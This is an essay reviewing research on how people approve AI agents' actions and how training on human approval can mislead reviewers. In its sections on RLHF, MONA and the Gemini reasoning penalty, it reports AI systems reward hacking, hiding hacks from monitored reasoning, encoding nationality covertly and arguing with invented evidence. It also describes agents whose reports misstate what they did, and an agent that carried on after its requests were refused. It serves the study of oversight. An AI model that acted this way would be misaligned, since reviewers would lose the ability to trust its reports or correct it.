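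Suppose she asks the agent to remove duplicate customer records from a database. It may first present a plan to copy the database, match records by email address, merge the matches and run some tests. If she approves, the agent starts work, and she then has to decide on individual steps. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally worked this way. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it waited by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file, though it could read and search files freely.

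*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that plans and previews of file changes give reviewers the most information. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

A session can run to hundreds of steps. People scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them, which is called approval fatigue, and many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

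In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic published its data on human approval to justify the change.

### Why users reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex and look harder at plans. It also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer would approve nearly all of those, so the approval rate does not measure how many users were rubber-stamping.

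A plan also gives the user more to object to. Suppose she objects to 3 per cent of steps, whether she sees them in a plan or one at a time, and rejects any plan containing a step she objects to. If her objections are independent, she will reject about 39 per cent of 16-step plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), even though she is equally careful with plans and prompts. Users may well be more careful with plans, but the two percentages do not show that they are.

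People can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to its method. A user may read it and realise that she asked for the wrong thing, or she may want to add a step. She loses little by rejecting the plan at that point, because the agent has not started the work. Some users probably rejected plans because the method looked strange, but Anthropic does not give the reasons for the rejections, so the 39 per cent figure does not measure resistance to unfamiliar methods.

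### Testing reviewers with a dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test, which inserts a known bad request among real ones to measure how often reviewers stop it. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

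The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was comparing human reviewers with its own product, and the setting may have made the reviewers less careful. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at stake, and could reasonably have assumed that nothing they approved would do lasting harm. The test is good evidence that people can miss obvious dangers in permission prompts, but programmers might look harder at commands that could delete their own work, so the 13.6 per cent figure may be too low for them.

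Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode, so the two groups may have involved different tasks.

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent fits approval fatigue, but other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster all along. Anthropic also does not report how often testers rejected harmless commands, so testers may have become more willing to approve any command, without a drop in d′.

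Two smaller experiments recorded both kinds of error. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her bank transactions. One group of 34 people decided on each action after reading a plain-language description of it.

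Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can find the problem only by connecting the request to earlier steps, as with the customer records in the public folder.

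The table shows how well reviewers did in each experiment. The d′ values measure how well they told unsafe requests from sound ones and are calculated from the published rates.

| Experiment | What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Sound requests rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A command | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Yan | Plain-language description | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
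| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues | User's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.8 |

Extra information made Hossain and colleagues' volunteers more cautious, but it also seems to have helped them tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts. Stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by a further 8 percentage points, though the uncertainty range runs from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. Reviewers who saw that statement took a median of 33 seconds per decision, compared with 16 seconds for those who saw the short description. Over 100 requests, the difference would be about 28 minutes.

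Anthropic's testers did much worse than participants in either of the smaller experiments, but plain language may not explain the difference. In those experiments, between 39 and 50 per cent of the requests were unsafe and nobody had to answer more than 18, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A programmer may go through an afternoon of requests without seeing a dangerous one.

Fewer requests may not be enough to make people careful. Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance and then faced an average of about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67 per cent of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is rough, because some people's rules had already blocked or allowed certain actions, but it suggests that fatigue is not the only reason people approve too much.

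### Why commands are hard to judge

A user may learn little about a command's effects from its wording. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, including some that described a weakness but no damage. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The reports show how these problems arise but not how common they are, because people rarely post about approvals that went well.

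The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. A reviewer who recognises the command may approve it without knowing what it will do. A reviewer may also resist a good plan because its method is unfamiliar. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex proposed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and searched for the result. The method was sound, but it could look strange to someone who would have opened the file and changed the word by hand.

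The Codex prompt also included an option to turn off future prompts for "sed -i", the part of the command that edits a file. A user who chose it would be approving later edits without seeing them, possibly to more important files.

Programmers therefore rely on rules of thumb. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading and deciding on every request "really is exhausting".

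In the same survey, 64 per cent said they checked a request more carefully if it was unexpected. This is the closest evidence on how people respond to an agent's unfamiliar methods, and it is encouraging, because an unfamiliar method is usually a better reason to check a plan than to reject it. But people may not check as carefully as they say. A request that uses a familiar method can also be unexpected because it goes beyond the task, as when an agent asks to delete an unrelated folder.

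Rejecting a command may not stop an agent from using the method behind it, because agents often look for another way to finish the task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed someone who had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting an action and rejecting a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may reuse a method the reviewer objected to through a different command, or abandon a sound method because the reviewer rejected a single command.

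### Trusting a plausible plan

Reviewing a whole plan avoids some of these problems, but people can still find a flawed plan convincing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an assistant based on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model. The assistant planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The researchers rated three of its initial plans as sound and three as flawed.

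About half of the participants could not edit the plans. On average, they trusted 87 per cent of the flawed plans and the same share of the sound ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart (d′ was about zero).

Some of the flaws were technical. One plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. The ratings also did not always predict results. Without human involvement, the assistant completed one task correctly 78 per cent of the time with a flawed plan, but completed another correctly only 6 per cent of the time even though the plan was sound. Participants had to say whether they trusted a plan to produce a correct outcome, so trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake.

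The other participants could edit the plans. They improved the currency plan slightly but made the three sound plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Such damage is a partial form of wrongful rejection, since the reviewer loses some of what the original plan offered. The experiment does not show whether participants changed steps because the steps looked strange.

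Approving a sound plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. For *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and compared what agents planned, did and reported afterwards. The final reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. A summary can reasonably leave out routine actions, but the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than its actions. A programmer who approved the plan and read only the report could easily think the agent had followed it.

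*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people missed errors when reviewing longer records that listed an agent's steps. A new display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

Reviewers are better at noticing a problem when something visibly fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed faulty code when it failed a visible check, but when the checks passed despite a defect, they often missed it and were still highly confident. Some had run only general checks that could not have revealed the defect.

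### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to step in. A programmer who no longer writes code might recognise fewer methods over time, so more of an agent's plans would look strange to her. She might also get used to the agent's methods without learning to judge them.

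The evidence for this kind of lasting decline is limited. Approval fatigue is a loss of attention, and a tired reviewer may recover after a break. One of the 12 people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said "my coding skills are getting rusty", but another thought the problem was discipline. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. That suggests agents can keep beginners from gaining a skill, which is different from experts losing one.

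Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people who write essays with language models have less connectivity between parts of the brain. This is weak evidence that a programmer will be worse at spotting a dangerous command six months later. None of this research compares how well reviewers catch an agent's errors before and after a long period of overseeing it.

Much of the evidence is about people who let AI do their work, and overseeing that work may have different effects. A programmer who reviews an agent's code all day gets less practice at writing code but more at reading it. If she examines the code properly, she might become a better reviewer. The evidence does not yet support the claim that overseeing AI makes people worse at overseeing it, though people plausibly lose skills they stop using.

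Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they do not show that it will fail. To test this, researchers could randomly assign programmers to work with or without agents for several months, then see which group caught more planted errors.

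### Would reviewers reject a strange but sound method?

None of these experiments varied how unfamiliar an agent's method was, and no published experiment on agent approval appears to have done so. Anthropic planted dangerous commands, and Yan included actions that the user had not requested. The study by He and colleagues compared sound plans with flawed ones, and Hossain and colleagues varied how much reviewers could see.

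A direct test could ask programmers to approve two sound ways to merge the same duplicate records, one familiar and one unfamiliar, along with an unsafe version of each. The requests would need to appear both early and late in a session. An alert programmer might reject the unfamiliar method even when it is sound. After 50 prompts, she might no longer reject sound methods, but only because she had stopped checking and was approving all four versions.

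## When human approval trains the AI

When a developer trains an AI system on human approvals, reviewers' mistakes influence what the next version proposes. Training can lead the system to stop proposing sound but unfamiliar plans, and it can make unsound plans harder to recognise.

### From ratings to reward

Developers commonly use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

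P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 0.2 gives 55 per cent and a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the AI until its answers score higher.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and whether the reward model predicts that the person will judge it correct. The developer wants correct answers, but training pushes the AI toward answers that the reward model predicts people will judge correct. A reward model that predicts people's judgments well will also predict their mistakes.

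Approvals of an agent's actions can be a weak training signal. Suppose a developer gives an agent 1 point for each approved command and none for a rejected one. Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of ordinary requests, and Anthropic's testers approved about 86 per cent of planted dangerous commands, so an ordinary command would earn 0.97 points on average and a dangerous one 0.86. If the dangerous command also raised the average reward for finishing the task by more than 0.11 points, training would favour it. After 50 prompts, testers approved about 95 per cent of dangerous commands, so a gain of more than 0.02 points would be enough. The two approval rates come from different people and settings, so this is only an illustration.

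### How selection amplifies a small preference

Suppose raters choose the more familiar of two equally good plans 55 per cent of the time. Nobody would notice a preference this slight in a single rater, but the reward model learns to score the more familiar plan 0.2 higher every time.

Now suppose the system generates n equally good plans, each with a 50 per cent chance of being familiar, and submits the one with the highest score. It submits an unfamiliar plan only if all n are unfamiliar, so the chance that the submitted plan is familiar is

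1 − (1/2)ⁿ

That is 75 per cent with two candidates, 94 per cent with four and 99.6 per cent with eight. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring plans more frequent.

Real plans differ in quality, and an unfamiliar plan would still win if it were more than 0.2 points better, so the preference does little harm in any single choice. But an overseer who hardly ever sees an unfamiliar plan cannot learn how often such plans are sound, and she may find the next one even stranger.

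A preference for fluent plans can do more harm. Suppose that on a hard task, 5 candidate plans in 100 are sound, 10 are unsound but convincing, and 85 are obviously wrong. The reward model scores the sound plans and the convincing unsound ones equally highly. A reviewer shown a random candidate would approve it 15 per cent of the time. If the system generates 16 candidates and submits the best-rated, she will approve 93 per cent of the time. The share of submitted plans that are sound rises from 5 to 31 per cent, so the selection is useful. But she now approves 89 per cent of the unsound plans she sees, up from 11 per cent, although her judgement has not changed.

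Developers could measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to work out which training pressures make a trait more common. Applied to familiarity, this method might show whether plans became more conventional because raters preferred conventional plans or because those plans worked better.

### The thousand plans after training

In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 plans were sound, and the unsound ones were three times as likely to look strange. Suppose the developer now trains the planner on reviewers' ratings. The planner still produces 100 unsound plans, but only 10 per cent of them look strange, down from 60 per cent.

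| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans that look strange | 180 | 180 |
| Unsound plans that look strange | 60 | 10 |
| Unsound share of familiar-looking plans | 40/760 (5.3%) | 90/810 (11.1%) |
| Sound share of strange plans | 180/240 (75%) | 180/190 (95%) |
| Value of rejecting all strange plans | 560 | 360 |
| Value of approving everything | 500 | 500 |

Familiar-looking plans are now twice as likely to be unsound, and strange plans are safer than familiar-looking ones. If the reviewer keeps rejecting strange plans, she turns down 20 per cent of the sound plans but only 10 per cent of the unsound ones. Her d′ falls from 1.1 to about −0.4, so she would do better to approve everything.

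This assumes that training does not change the sound plans. If it made sound plans look familiar at the same rate as unsound ones, only 30 sound plans would still look strange, and 90 of the 960 familiar-looking plans (9.4 per cent) would be unsound. Rejecting strange plans would be worth 510, slightly more than approving everything, but it would stop only 10 of the 100 unsound plans. In both cases the reviewer would see fewer strange plans than before and might conclude that the planner had improved.

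### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human judgements has this effect. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They tried two reward models for the question-answering task, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

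Because the researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, they imitated how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests.

Thirty-five people judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. None of them knew whether an output came from before or after training.

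| Task and basis of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. Each question had two possible answers, and with the first reward model the evaluators did worse than chance.

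The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. But the model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they contained fewer of the common slips that evaluators looked for first. The programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators rely more on their tests. On the questions, the model argued for wrong answers more consistently and backed them with invented evidence that people found more believable.

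These results concern hidden errors and opacity, and nobody measured whether the programs' methods were unfamiliar. However, the loss of common slips resembles what happened to the unsound plans in the table of 1,000. The flawed reward seems to have caused this, because when the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the model's answers improved and misled people far less often.

The models were small even by 2024 standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human approval, though it correlated with the evaluators' judgements almost as strongly as those judgements correlated with one another (0.59, compared with 0.63).

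Farquhar and colleagues describe 2025 work by Liang and others that showed raters the simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they rated it. This could expose persuasive advice that leads to a bad result. Farquhar and colleagues still prefer ratings made without knowledge of the outcome, because an outcome can look good for reasons the rater does not see.

### MONA: rewarding only what the overseer expects to work

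In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a step includes everything that follows from it. If r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second and so on, training makes the first step maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ discounts later rewards. A step that looks pointless can therefore become common because it pays off later, as move 37 did. So can a step that sets up a way of cheating.

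Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the later terms:

1. The system takes a step.
2. An overseer forecasts how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
3. The system's reward for the step is that forecast, plus any immediate reward.
4. The system takes its next step, which earns a separate reward. Training does not pass any of it back to the first step.

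Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks only whether the tests are correct, so thorough tests and trivial tests both earn 1 point. The program then earns 0.6 points against thorough tests and 1 point against trivial ones. Ordinary training favours trivial tests because the two steps together earn 2 points with them and 1.6 with thorough tests. Under MONA, the tests earn only their own 1 point either way, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer trivial ones.

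The first MONA experiment had this structure, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the agent. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were correct but trivially easy, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA's programs earned less measured reward but did better on the good tests, even though both methods used the same ratings.

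In the second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its rewritten version. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model did not mention nationality but still scored higher than it could have without that information. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, the Welsh teacher had a "very low debt-to-income ratio" and the English one had "very little disposable income". The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

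A person reading those summaries would have seen ordinary, relevant remarks about income and expenses. The result clearly shows that a bad strategy can consist entirely of familiar-looking steps.

The third experiment used a simple program that pushed blocks around a grid. The program was supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera would then end the task. When training took enough later steps into account, the program learned to block the camera with one block and score twice, but it did not do this under MONA. MONA worked even when the overseer's forecasts were imperfect, but when they were very poor, the program could not do the task without taking some later rewards into account.

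MONA depends on the overseer making a real forecast. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval of each summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it. The summaries soon conveyed nationality through their tone again. Consulting a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer set up a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid up the value of a summary she would have rejected.

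### What MONA gives up

An overseer can see the value of a plan she could not have devised, so MONA can still produce plans better than her own. But it will not reinforce a method whose value she cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to achieve this way. MONA in effect filters out such methods during training, which avoids harmful strategies that nobody understands but also loses excellent ones.

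The approval threshold applies to this choice too. At the earlier value of 0.8, giving up all the strategies the overseer can't follow is worthwhile unless more than 80 per cent of them are sound. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the risks from systems at the time were too limited to justify this loss, and recommended MONA only for special cases and more capable systems.

MONA also does not solve the problem that Wen and colleagues found. Because the reward for each step depends on the overseer's opinion, training can still favour steps that persuade her. Farquhar and colleagues note that letting the agent explain each step before she rates it may make this more likely.

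MONA's protection depends on what counts as a step. When an agent exposes customer records in two steps, as in the earlier example, MONA removes any incentive to take the first for the sake of the second. If one long script combines both actions, the overseer has to notice the problem in it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### When a penalty falls on written reasoning

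Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can check that reasoning for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

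Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26 per cent more frequent in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

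An overseer who rejected every solution whose reasoning mentioned a hack would have caught 89 per cent of hacks at the start and 64 per cent at the end. By the end, the reasoning also mentioned hacks far less often, so she could easily have concluded that the model was cheating less.

This was a single small run, and no released model came from it. But in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

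Models can also conceal information without being penalized for revealing it. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once reversed the monitor's penalty by mistake, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still conveyed nationality indirectly instead of mentioning it, probably because it already tended to avoid explicit mentions.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive more generally. Breaking a safety rule raises an agent's expected reward when the extra reward for completing its task exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 10 points and the penalty is 50. If the monitor catches 30 per cent of violations, the expected penalty is 15 points, so obeying yields more reward. If further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, and it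 catches only 10 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 5 points and breaking the rule yields more reward. Baum concludes that more training can make such a system less safe. The argument is about what training rewards and does not establish how often real systems respond in this way.

### Training for legibility

Developers can also reward a model for producing work that is easy to check, a property that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with the original model's solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier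 Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

The researchers then added a verifier, a model trained with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, and alternated between training the two. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The larger model learned to play a helpful role, in which it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" role, in which it earned reward for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. The researchers added each round's wrong solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so the same trick soon stopped working.

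By the end of training, people could check the helpful solutions about as accurately as the original model's. But the model's accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Whether training for legible plans is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how harmful errors are. Suppose training for correctness raises the number of sound plans from 900 in 1,000 to 950, but the reviewer can no longer check the plans and approves them all. If an unsound plan does four times as much harm as a sound one does good, the total value is 950 − 200 = 750. Training for legibility produces only 925 sound plans, but the reviewer can now stop 60 of the 75 unsound ones while wrongly rejecting 20 sound ones, for a total of 905 − 60 = 845. If the harm and the good were equal, the illegible plans would total 900 and the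 legible ones 890, so training for legibility would be slightly worse.

Rewarding the model only for convincing the verifier did not make its solutions significantly easier for people to judge, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this comparison came from a pilot study with design flaws. Their main method required knowing the right answer to every training problem, which is possible in school mathematics but not in sepsis treatment. They also tested only one set of fairly easy problems.

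The legibility tax may be avoidable. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, train one model to find correct solutions and a second to translate them into a form that is easy to check. The first model can then use whatever method works best, and in mathematics a reviewer can still check the translated solution line by line. A treatment plan can't be checked this way, and a translator trained to make it clear might only make it more persuasive.

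## Procedures that help reviewers judge unfamiliar plans

Developers can train an AI system to produce plans that are easier to check. Most reviewers have to use whatever system their employer bought, but they can change how they reach a decision or test a plan without understanding its method. Most trials of these procedures gave people wrong advice that looked ordinary, so there is much better evidence about wrongful approvals than about people rejecting sound plans because they seem strange.

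### Recording one's own answer first

A reviewer who commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should reduce wrongful approvals, because a difference gives her a reason to look again, but it may increase wrongful rejections, because she now has her own answer to defend.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions" on 199 people online. These are designs that make people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given one of the three designs, in which they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked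 a button.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong advice. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also used correct advice less. The three designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than a 30-second wait. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. When the advice was wrong, participants tended to do better with the designs they liked less.

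Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiments also found that final accuracy was almost the same whether participants answered first or saw the advice first.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians answer before or after consulting an AI. In the trial, 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They scored 75 per cent with conventional resources, 82 per cent when they answered before consulting the AI and 85 per cent when the AI went first. The 3-point difference between the orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's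 analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026). The AI alone averaged 87 per cent and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measured how well physicians used good advice, and answering first may have made them use less of it.

Physicians in the trial who answered first pasted their answers into the AI system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's input. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when it had seen them and 3 per cent of the time when it had not. A physician might take the match as confirmation when the AI had partly copied her. A reviewer who records her own answer should therefore keep it from the system until the system has produced its plan.

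### Questions about a plan's assumptions

A reviewer may have no plan of her own to compare with an AI's forty-step plan, but she can still answer questions about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 214 people, who saw an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another said how the result would change if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group answered no questions.

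People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. But in a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group's odds of an accurate judgement were less than half the control group's.

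The adjusted results also reverse the order of all four groups and which tasks were hardest. One possible explanation is that the analysis counted inaccurate judgements instead of accurate ones, in which case the questions about assumptions did help. The paper does not explain the reversal, so it is weak support for this procedure.

Listing an agent's assumptions does not seem to be enough to make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

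### Using the system's confidence

An AI system can attach a confidence figure to each plan. If the figures are accurate, a reviewer can compare them with her approval threshold. This could help her reject fewer good plans and approve fewer bad ones, but a high figure on a bad plan could make her more likely to approve it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied confidence in a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. People and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed.

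The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority 71.3 per cent. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

Showing the confidence figure to the raters was less useful. On the low-confidence sentences, raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning to its verdict raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but also made raters significantly worse when it was wrong. Search results alone did no such harm, but they did not help when the AI was right either. Jain and colleagues found that only search results with quoted evidence, shown without a verdict or reasoning, helped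 when the AI was right, raising accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent, and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help for raters, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy.

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with confidence figures made the raters less accurate. An organisation that adopts this kind of aid would need to test it again as its reviewers improve.

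A system's confidence figure can be accurate on average and still mislead reviewers about unfamiliar plans. Suppose a system submits 900 familiar plans, of which 95 per cent are sound, and 100 unfamiliar ones, of which half are sound. If it reports 90 per cent confidence in every plan, the figure is almost exactly right overall, since 905 of the 1,000 are sound. But a reviewer who approves every plan above 80 per cent confidence would approve all the unfamiliar ones, including the 50 that are unsound. The reviewer needs to know how often the system has been right about plans of the same kind.

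### Letting reviewers adjust the plan

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use a statistical model. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

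The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered. In a further study with 816 people, 71 per cent chose the model when they could move its forecasts by 10 percentiles, 68 per cent when they could move them by only 2, and 47 per cent when they could not change them.

Letting people make large changes was riskier. In a study of airline passenger rankings, people who could change half of the model's forecasts by any amount chose the model more often than people who could not change any, but their forecasts were no better. Their changes, and the poor forecasts of those who still refused the model, cancelled out the gain from using it more often.

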